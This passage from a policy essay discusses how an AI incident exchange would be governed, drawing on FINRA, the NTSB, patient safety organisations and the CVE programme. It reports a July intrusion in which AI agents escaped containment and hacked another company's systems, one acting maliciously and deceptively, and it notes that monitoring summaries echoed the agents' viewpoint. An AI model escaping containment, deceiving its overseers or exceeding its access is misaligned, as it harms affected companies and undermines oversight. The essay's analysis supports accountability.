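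Recusals, in which members withdraw from cases that concern them, also affect the vote count. If the five drafters formed the findings committee and it reviewed the July intrusion, Hugging Face would presumably have to withdraw, and Nvidia with it. If a finding still needed three votes, any one of the three remaining members could block it. If it needed only a majority of those left, two companies could approve it, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, which both sell security products. The committee would need substitutes, preferably from the public list but otherwise from the same segments as the absent members.

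### Linux Foundation projects and FINRA

Many Linux Foundation projects sell membership in tiers. Each top-tier company pays the most and appoints its own representative to the governing board. Lower-tier companies pay less and together elect a few representatives, and a technical committee often has a seat too. This is a sensible way to run a software project, where sponsors pay for events and staff while engineers decide what goes into the code. It also stops a single sponsor from dominating, as long as enough others buy top-tier seats.

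The standard membership tiers would suit an incident exchange less well. Any company that could afford the top tier could have a seat, so the number of seats each segment held would depend on its wealth and interest in the subject. Ten chip, cloud and security companies could each buy a seat, while an individual researcher or a small open-weight developer might share one representative with a hundred other members. If SAFE used the standard tiers for its budget board, it would need to choose its findings committee differently.

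US brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for them, but its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. A public governor may not have a significant business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. Governors serve three-year terms and can't serve more than two in a row.

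Reserving board seats by firm size would be useful in AI, which has a few very large developers and many small ones. If every firm had an equal vote for each seat, small developers would win all the seats, and if votes were proportional to revenue, large developers would.

FINRA's public majority is less independent than it looks, since the existing board appoints the public governors from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, is a stronger check. It oversees FINRA, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Most brokers who deal with the public also have to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a vote can't easily leave. SAFE would have neither a supervisor nor compulsory membership, so its board would have to earn trust mainly through its own composition.

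### The plan for SAFA

FINRA is also the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the rival body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulator like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had discussed a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,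 publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

The companies plan to run SAFA without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of SAFA's duties. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. It would also set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

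Writing the reporting standard would give SAFA influence over incident databases even if it never held any reports. If the standard left out cases where an agent used a public web form without permission, developers following it would not record them, and SAFE or a government would have trouble finding them later. SAFE's drafters, on the other side, also faced the temptation to choose definitions that suited them when they wrote their list of reportable events.

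The labs have a reasonable case for SAFA. Testing the most advanced models takes expensive computing and scarce specialists, and Hassabis argues that most of the money would have to come from industry. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the federal testing centre has the expertise or the funds. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that the labs first sought a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

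Without a federal overseer, SAFA would have FINRA's industry funding but no agency able to overrule it. Stan notes that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. They had not settled its membership either, and the three founders would start with all the votes. All three sell access to proprietary models, so a cap on any one vendor's votes would not address their shared interest.

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and give competitors, especially open-source developers, little say in its standards. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face its first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Skipping the first round would save them some work, but SAFA would decide which models count as "frontier", and a developer whose model first qualified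 in 2028 might have to follow rules written without its input in 2027.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His company competes with all three founders, so he has an interest too, but a company that isn't involved in writing a rule can hardly find out whether the founders wrote it for safety or for convenience. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. That would avoid a cartel, but it would leave each company to decide what counts as an incident.

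SAFA's founders seem to want credibility with both parties. Their candidates for leadership include Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser under Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano could not fill a seat reserved for independent members while he is on that board, and METR's part in reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion would need to be disclosed. Respected people would be a weak safeguard if the founders could replace them, so the rules for appointment and removal matter more than the first appointments.

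In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed giving the job to an international body instead of industry. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Google and Nvidia would have less influence over such a body, but governments would have to agree on its seats, and the United States and China would each want enough votes to protect their own developers.

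Until governments reach such an agreement, SAFA and SAFE could at least write the incident-reporting standard together. The two groups could have equal votes on a joint committee, with the deciding votes held by public members whom neither group appointed. Neither group could then pass a definition alone, and a developer would not have to choose between two forms written by its competitors.

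## Conflict-of-interest rules for people who investigate incidents

A balanced board can still approve a slanted finding, because by the time it votes, the investigators have already decided which logs to request, whom to interview and which cause to put first. The people best qualified to investigate usually have a stake in the result. After the July intrusion, OpenAI's engineers knew most about how its containment had failed, and Hugging Face's engineers knew most about how the agents had got in. Most other specialists worked for rival developers, for security firms that sell protection against agents, or for customers and suppliers of the companies involved.

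An exchange that excluded everyone with a conflict of interest would have trouble interpreting the logs. If it let them all in without conditions, companies would be judging themselves and their competitors. Other industries manage these conflicts with rules that range from declaring an interest to staying away from a subject for a year or more.

### Declaration and recusal

The mildest rule requires investigators to declare their interests. They list their employers, shareholdings, consulting contracts and close relatives' jobs, and the exchange shows the list to anyone who relies on their work. The exchange loses no expertise, because nobody has to leave.

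An AI exchange would need to ask investigators about their past and future ties to AI companies as well as their current ones. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some qualified assessors come from AI companies and may own shares in them that they cannot sell yet. Others may depend on repeat contracts from one company, or later take a job there.

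Organisations have conflicts of interest too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but anyone reading Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI ought to know about the reported offer.

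Declaring a conflict of interest leaves the reader to work out how much it mattered, and people are bad at this. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not have to, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough.

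Recusal is stronger because it removes the person with the interest from the case. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to cover its competitors if the article discloses the conflict. That may be enough for journalism, but it would leave a gap in an incident exchange, because an analyst married to an Anthropic engineer has almost as much reason to favour a harsh finding about OpenAI as a gentle one about Anthropic.

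A workable rule would require investigators to withdraw if they have ties to a company involved in the incident, to its owner or to a direct competitor, and to declare any other interests. Requiring everyone a finding might affect to withdraw would be impractical, since a finding about open-weight models affects most of the industry. Someone other than the investigator should decide whether withdrawal or a declaration is needed. Investigators who withdraw should also lose access to the file, because they could still influence colleagues informally if they kept reading the drafts.

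### Separating facts from analysis: the NTSB

Recusal solves little if the only people who understand a system work for its manufacturer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has about 400 employees and cannot keep a specialist for every aircraft and engine. Its party system lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts of an accident but excludes them from determining the cause.

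The NTSB's investigator-in-charge chooses the parties to an investigation. Only the FAA has a right to take part. Other organisations qualify only if their staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and they can supply technical experts. Party representatives must follow the NTSB's directions and sign a statement accepting its rules. They may not be lawyers or represent insurers or people claiming damages, and where practicable they must be people who were not directly involved in the accident.

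An NTSB specialist leads each working group, which covers a subject such as engines, structures or the crew's actions. A Boeing engineer in the structures group might explain how a part should look, and an airline engineer might provide the part's maintenance record. The group examines the wreckage together and agrees on its factual notes.

NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties. Each party may submit its own proposed cause and recommendations, which the NTSB puts on the public record. But the Board's members, five when every seat is filled, vote on the probable cause. Federal law bars the FAA from taking part in that decision, so the regulator cannot help judge whether its own oversight failed.

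The rules also limit what parties can say during an investigation, and the NTSB has enforced them. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California in which the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system had been steering. Tesla had released details about the crash before investigators vetted them. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice because its agreement with the NTSB would have stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety.

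In 2024 the NTSB penalised Boeing for giving reporters non-public information about a door plug that had blown out of a 737 in flight. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the investigators produced, and could not question other participants at the hearing. This intermediate penalty is useful because expelling a manufacturer would also deprive the investigation of its expertise.

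The main criticism is that the parties often become defendants in later lawsuits. At the end of the 1990s the RAND Corporation reviewed the system at the NTSB's request and warned that the prospect of lawsuits could compromise it. RAND recommended relying more on independent experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories. The rules keep lawyers out of the working groups, but an engineer whose employer may owe damages knows which facts will cost the employer money.

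Victims' families complain that they and their lawyers cannot be parties to the investigation, while the manufacturer learns a great deal about the accident months before they do. The law offsets this a little by barring both sides from using the Board's report as evidence in a damages suit, though the investigators' factual reports may be admissible.

The separation is effective against powerful companies at least sometimes. After a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that there was no evidence the rudder had malfunctioned. In 1999 the Board found that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command.

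An AI exchange could easily copy the division of labour. OpenAI's engineers could confirm what each log entry meant and Hugging Face's could explain which of its systems the agents had reached, but neither group would write the paragraph on causes. The NTSB's legal powers would be harder to copy. Tesla still had to give the NTSB data after leaving the investigation, whereas a company that left a voluntary exchange could take its logs with it.

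### Banning some participants: Patient Safety Organizations

Lawmakers consider some interests too strong for any procedure to contain. An American example involves the Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs) that Congress created for health care in 2005. A hospital signs a contract with a PSO and sends it confidential reports of errors and near misses. The PSO compares reports from several hospitals and advises them. With some exceptions, courts cannot order the hospital or the PSO to hand over this material.

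To get on the federal list, an organisation must certify that it meets these rules, among others:

- Improving patient safety and the quality of care is its main activity.
- In every 24 months it has contracts with at least two health care providers.
- It discloses any other financial, contractual or reporting ties to a provider whose reports it reviews, and whether that provider controls it. The government publishes the disclosure and judges whether the PSO can still do the work fairly.
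- If it belongs to a larger organisation, it stores the reports separately, does not disclose them to the rest of that organisation without authorisation, and has a mission that does not conflict with its parent's.

Health insurers cannot be patient safety organizations (PSOs), and neither can anything an insurer owns, manages or controls. An insurer could use a record of surgical errors to raise a hospital's premiums or refuse to pay it, so hospitals would stop writing such records. Bodies that license or accredit providers, enforce health care rules or run compulsory reporting systems cannot be PSOs either, but they may set up a separate component that qualifies if it shares no staff with them.

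These bans have fairly clear equivalents in AI. Companies that insure developers against lawsuits would be the first to exclude, followed by funds that trade AI shares, which could profit from an unpublished report within minutes. The planned SAFA would certify auditors, much as an accrediting body does, so under the PSO rules it could not host the reports itself. The rule for parent organisations would stop SAFE's staff from passing reports to the rest of the Open Secure AI Alliance without authorisation.

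The patient safety organization (PSO) model has weaknesses too. A hospital chain can own the PSO that analyses its own hospitals' errors, as long as the PSO makes the required disclosures and meets the other conditions. Hospitals also choose their PSO and often pay it, so a PSO that gives unwelcome advice could lose customers. Patients cannot see the reports about their own care, and courts have disagreed about how far the secrecy rules extend. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use those rules to withhold records that state law required them to keep.

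A 2019 review by the US health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO), and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But the plan to combine PSO data in a national database had made slow progress, partly because PSOs collected it in different formats.

### Cooling-off periods

All these rules mainly cover an investigator's present interests. A cooling-off period covers the investigator's recent and next jobs. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer had worked on the company's audit while at the firm.

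A one-year rule for people joining an exchange would be easy to enforce, because the exchange decides who works on which case. Someone who left Google in March could analyse an incident at a hospital in June but not one at Google. The drawback is that people who have recently worked on agents know the most about them, and AI changes a lot in a year. They could still help the investigators as witnesses.

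Controlling where analysts work next would be harder. California voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor or a former client, and several of the largest developers are headquartered there. A more practical rule would require analysts to report job discussions immediately and withdraw from any case involving the prospective employer. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single AI company, as listed companies in Britain must do with their auditors.

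### METR's terms at OpenAI

The best test so far of independence in an AI investigation is the inquiry by METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Unusually, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states the inquiry's terms in detail.

Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was a contractor for METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

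OpenAI controlled the investigators' access to evidence. They could not search its systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later, larger set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which left much less room for selection. METR estimates that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on that board.

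The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier said such an investigation should ask. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, since many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, but its answer could shift some blame to the test's designers. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had said in July that a full inquiry should look for that root cause and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

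METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute. The investigators could not have analysed so much data in six days without this help, so OpenAI partly determined how thorough the investigation was.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. METR kept the right to say whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement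 calls during editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR analysed them with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation. This was a further problem that no ethics form would catch. METR found that the model's summaries tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and that one failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out. An exchange could avoid this problem by using another developer's model, but no company would want its secret records on a rival's servers. An open-weight model on the host's own machines would be better if it were good enough.

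The published report deserves a fair amount of trust on what the agents did and much less on why OpenAI failed to stop them, which it did not examine. METR's position also shows why an exchange should not rely on investigators who need companies' permission for each job. METR says in an earlier assessment of companies' AI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but many of the findings an exchange would exist to produce are comparisons.

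Later agreements were clearer but still left OpenAI a good deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by a non-profit research laboratory, due to start in early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may screen them for conflicts of interest, which lets the company being assessed apply the conflict rules to its assessors. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind mainly involved in the July intrusion.

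Apollo Research, another assessor, has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement.

METR and Apollo Research disagree about payment. METR depends on donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in larger, established industries. To satisfy both, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company pays its own.

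### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules for investigators do little good if witnesses are afraid to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the intrusion.

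OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, traces the case to an article about the design of OpenAI's latest model. The company began a leak inquiry and suspected the three of passing information about its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the encrypted messaging service Signal. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*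 (2026), carried by KJZZ.

The researchers deny sharing company secrets and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed confidential details before sharing a proposal with him. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to end her access to it nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters, and METR declined to comment.

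Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and a company may have good legal reasons not to. But when an employer gives no written reasons for firing someone, its remaining staff have to guess which conversations are dangerous. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers wrote to OpenAI asking it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

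The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. This had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz argues that those agreements still fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic's deal with METR offers "employee-like access" but excludes details of model designs.

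An exchange could avoid much of this trouble by agreeing with its members, before an incident occurs, on how investigators may talk to their staff. Each member would name the staff who may speak to investigators, list the subjects they must not discuss, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering questions within those limits. The exchange would keep its own record of the conversations, which could be checked if a company later accused an employee of leaking to investigators.

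### A worked case

Suppose developer A's agent escapes from a test and enters the systems of company B, which supplier C owns. C also sells chips to A and A's competitors. Before the incident, A had hired an outside assessor to review its containment.

| Who | Supply evidence | Analyse it | Vote on the finding | Hear an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company B | Yes | No | No | No |
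| Supplier C | Yes, if its products or staff were involved | No | No | No |
| A's outside assessor | Yes | No | No | No |
| A's competitors | Only general technical information | No | Yes, after declaring the interest | No |
| Insurers and lawyers for A, B or C | No | No | No | No |
| The host's analysts, with no recent ties to A, B, C or A's competitors | They collect it | Yes | No | No |
| Public members of the findings committee | No | No | Yes | No |
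| Appeal panel of outsiders | No | No | No | Yes |

A would supply the agent's logs and make available the engineers who could explain them, and B would supply records of the intrusion. Both would check the factual account for errors, and each could add a written statement of what it thought had caused the incident. The host's analysts would then analyze the incident without A or B. An analyst who had left B eight months earlier could describe B's systems but could not join the analysis.

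C's only connection with the intrusion is that it owns B, but that gives it a stake in the findings. A finding that blamed B's security would reduce B's value, and a finding that blamed A could embarrass a large customer. Nobody outside C can tell which of these opposing interests is stronger, so C's representative should withdraw along with B's. The same should apply if C had agreed to buy B but not yet completed the purchase.

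The outside assessor's earlier report on A's containment would be useful evidence, and the exchange should ask A for the unredacted version. The assessor should not analyse the incident, because its own review may have missed the fault.

Allowing competitors of the developer under investigation to vote is a compromise. They gain if that developer looks careless, but excluding every developer would leave the decision to committee members who have never built a model. The competitors would see the draft finding but not the developer's logs, and public members should outnumber them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is stricter and would not normally give a rival manufacturer any role.

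After the vote, A, B or C could appeal on the grounds that the analysts had made an error, ignored new evidence or broken the conflict rules. At the NTSB, the Board itself decides such petitions, so the people who approved a report may also judge complaints about it. An exchange could instead choose a panel of perhaps three people each year, before anyone knew which cases would come up. A retired accident investigator, a computer scientist and a former judge could serve, provided none had worked for a member in the previous year or owned shares in one. The panel could send the finding back to different analysts but would not rewrite it, because it would not have seen most of the evidence.

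## Who decides what counts as a finding

A company can report a failure on time, with full logs, and still keep it out of an exchange's findings by arguing about its category. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the developer could call this misuse because the customer gave the agent more access than the manual recommends, expected behaviour because the manual warns that agents sometimes delete files, or out of scope because nobody broke into anything. Each description might be accurate, and each would remove the deletion from the count of control failures.

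Decisions about how to classify individual reports can change how developers compare. If two developers each submit 50 reports of agents exceeding their permissions, and the first gets 30 of its reports classed as misuse while the second gets five, the exchange will count 20 failures at the first and 45 at the second. Readers would conclude that the second developer's agents were more than twice as unreliable.

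Software security has dealt with this problem for 27 years. The CVE programme lets many vendors make the first decision on whether their own products have a vulnerability.

### How a vulnerability gets its identifier

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the CVE programme, and the federal agency CISA oversees it. MITRE itself numbers only a minority of vulnerabilities. More than 530 "numbering authorities" can also assign numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, open-source projects and national response teams.

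The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. Under them, a flaw normally goes through four steps:

1. The person who found the flaw contacts the numbering authority that covers the product, which is often the vendor.
2. The authority decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, which roughly means a weakness that somebody could exploit to read data, change it or make a system unavailable.
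3. If it is, the authority reserves an identifier, which usually stays private while the vendor prepares a fix.
4. Once the authority has made the identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish a record that names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw.

A vendor can usually do this faster than anyone else, because it has the source code and knows how the product should behave. It can also release the identifier together with the fix, so customers and security tools use the same name from the start. A central staff would struggle to keep up with the volume. The programme published more than 67,000 new identifiers in 2026 up to 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). When the programme had 470 contributors, board members told The Record that voluntary contributions made up about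 90 percent of its material.

The vendor also has reasons to refuse an identifier, because it can alarm customers and competitors can count how many a product has. Vendors draft the list of products they cover and may leave out those they no longer support, although a supervising body must approve the list.

The rules sensibly limit this conflict of interest. Other authorities should agree when a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, but they don't have to agree when it decides that there is none. If an authority still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should issue the identifier so that people have a name for the issue they are debating.

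SC Media reports that in September CISA proposed measuring the programme's governance partly by how many conflicts of interest it identifies and resolves. A low number could mean either few conflicts or poor detection.

### When the vendor refuses

An organisation called a "Root" supervises each group of numbering authorities. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to number it, or does not reply within 72 hours, the Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, another authority must issue the identifier within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal.

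A vendor is in a stronger position while the flaw is secret. If it admits the vulnerability but declines to assign it an identifier, the researcher can ask another authority. If it denies the vulnerability exists, the researcher has to open a formal dispute. This gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish flaws before they are fixed, because doing so may get them a quicker decision.

A researcher who disputes a CVE decision first goes to the authority that made it, which reviews its own work. The researcher can then appeal to the Root, to a Top-Level Root such as MITRE, and finally to the Council of Roots, which may decline to hear the case. The CVE Program's original policy (2022) gave an authority three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a new version replaced that policy in July 2025, so the deadlines may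 have changed.

The organizations that hear disputes may have interests too. Red Hat, which sells software, is a Root and hears complaints that authorities under it have refused to issue identifiers. MITRE issues identifiers as an authority of last resort and also hears disputes about published records, so it could review its own decision.

The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 7 January describe one dispute. A researcher had reported a flaw to a vendor that was its own numbering authority, and the vendor did not at first regard it as a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf. The vendor's refusal delayed the record, but the second authority eventually published it after MITRE put the two in touch.

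Employees of Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom attended, but the minutes do not name the vendor, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone should have withdrawn from the discussion.

The minutes also record that the 72-hour period starts only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the researcher reports it. The August rules set a deadline for the Root once it learns that a vendor has refused to number a public flaw, but a vendor still "investigating" a secret flaw has no comparable deadline. An AI exchange should count its deadline from the day it receives a report.

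Vendors often have good reasons to refuse to assign an identifier. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, assigns its own CVE identifiers. According to a post by its lead developer, who posts as bagder, the project declined to number a flaw because of the circumstances, and the reporter escalated the case to MITRE. In the same thread, another software maintainer joked that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". Identifiers improve researchers' reputations and damage vendors'.

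AI has made the problem worse. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a GitHub manager told a conference that inaccurate AI-generated reports had flooded maintainers in the first four months of 2026. The reports have improved since then, but the remaining bad ones are harder to spot.

### How the catalogue marks disagreement

If the disagreement continues after publication, the authority can mark the record "disputed". It must explain why in the record, and programme members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. Rejecting a record, by contrast, withdraws its identifier.

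In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted how often each happens. The last column of this table is calculated from his figures.

| Year on the identifier | Total records | Still marked disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 44% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 13% |

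About three or four records in every thousand are tagged as disputed. In each of the three years, most disputed records survived, though by a much smaller margin in 2024. Beardsley suggests three possible reasons disputes are rare: disputing a record may be too much trouble, authorities may be suppressing disputes, or most records may be fine. His figures can't show which is right. They also can't show how often vendors refuse, because a researcher who gave up after the first refusal would leave no record to count.

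A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) complained that disputes lack nuance and often stay open forever. The contributor proposed a separate stage for problems that don't qualify for an identifier but that users should still know about. At another CVE Board meeting, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others thought it was more useful to show both sides.

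### Where the model strains for AI

Two leading AI developers have joined the programme as vendors. OpenAI was a numbering authority for its own products by November 2025, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have also received temporary permission to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in other companies' software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they may not do this for products of vendors that are themselves numbering authorities, so neither company can use the pilot to number flaws in the other's products. They must give other vendors 72 hours to arrange an identifier before issuing one themselves.

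OpenAI's (2025) policy for its own products excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and ways around its usage policies. OpenAI directs reports of these to separate safety channels. Under the policy, OpenAI also will not issue identifiers for misconfigurations, and generally will not issue them for flaws on its own servers.

These exclusions have plausible justifications. Customers usually don't have to do anything about a flaw that OpenAI can fix on its own servers. The CVE rules also advise against treating every way around an inherently imperfect detection system as a vulnerability, and many jailbreaks could fit that description. But the rules forbid an authority from refusing an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, so the exclusion for servers needs a better reason than where the software runs.

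The line between security and safety is also blurry. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes a security vulnerability as something present in the code or model before anyone finds it. A safety hazard can change as society's expectations do. Prompt injection falls into both categories, because it can make a model leak personal data or produce harmful text. A developer that can choose the category can also choose which of its teams handles the report and whether the report gets a public number.

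An ordinary software flaw usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps, but an agent might take a forbidden action in only one run out of 500. A developer that tried to reproduce the failure 100 times would have an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing, and could honestly reply that it could not confirm the report. It would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, the failure would occur about 2,000 times.

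An exchange should therefore ask for the number of attempts and failures, instead of asking whether a failure is reproducible. Fixes would need to be reported the same way. Retraining that reduced the failure rate from one in 500 to one in 5,000 would be a real improvement, but calling the fault fixed would be misleading.

A CVE record must name an affected product, but an agent's failure may depend on the model, its permissions, the tools around it and the people supervising it. The July intrusion had several causes. The flaw in another company's software would clearly qualify for a CVE identifier, and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing might. The causes at OpenAI, such as its failed containment, probably would not, partly because the rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Someone who relied only on the CVE catalogue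 would therefore find one or two flaws, and probably none of OpenAI's.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. At a CVE Program forum on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026), Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys argued that records should show how attackers combine several flaws. A CISA official said there that it is sometimes unclear who should assign a number to a flaw in an abandoned project or in a component that other software uses.

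Under the rules, a flaw gets a single identifier if the affected products share the vulnerable code; otherwise, each product should get its own. A jailbreak that works on models from six developers would need six identifiers, even though it is one problem. Each developer could reject its own report, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern. An AI exchange would do better to publish one finding that lists the models analysts tested, the failure rate for each, and the models nobody had tested.

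### Who classifies AI incidents now

Wei and Heim wrote that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. The three collections below differ in who does the sorting and what they accept.

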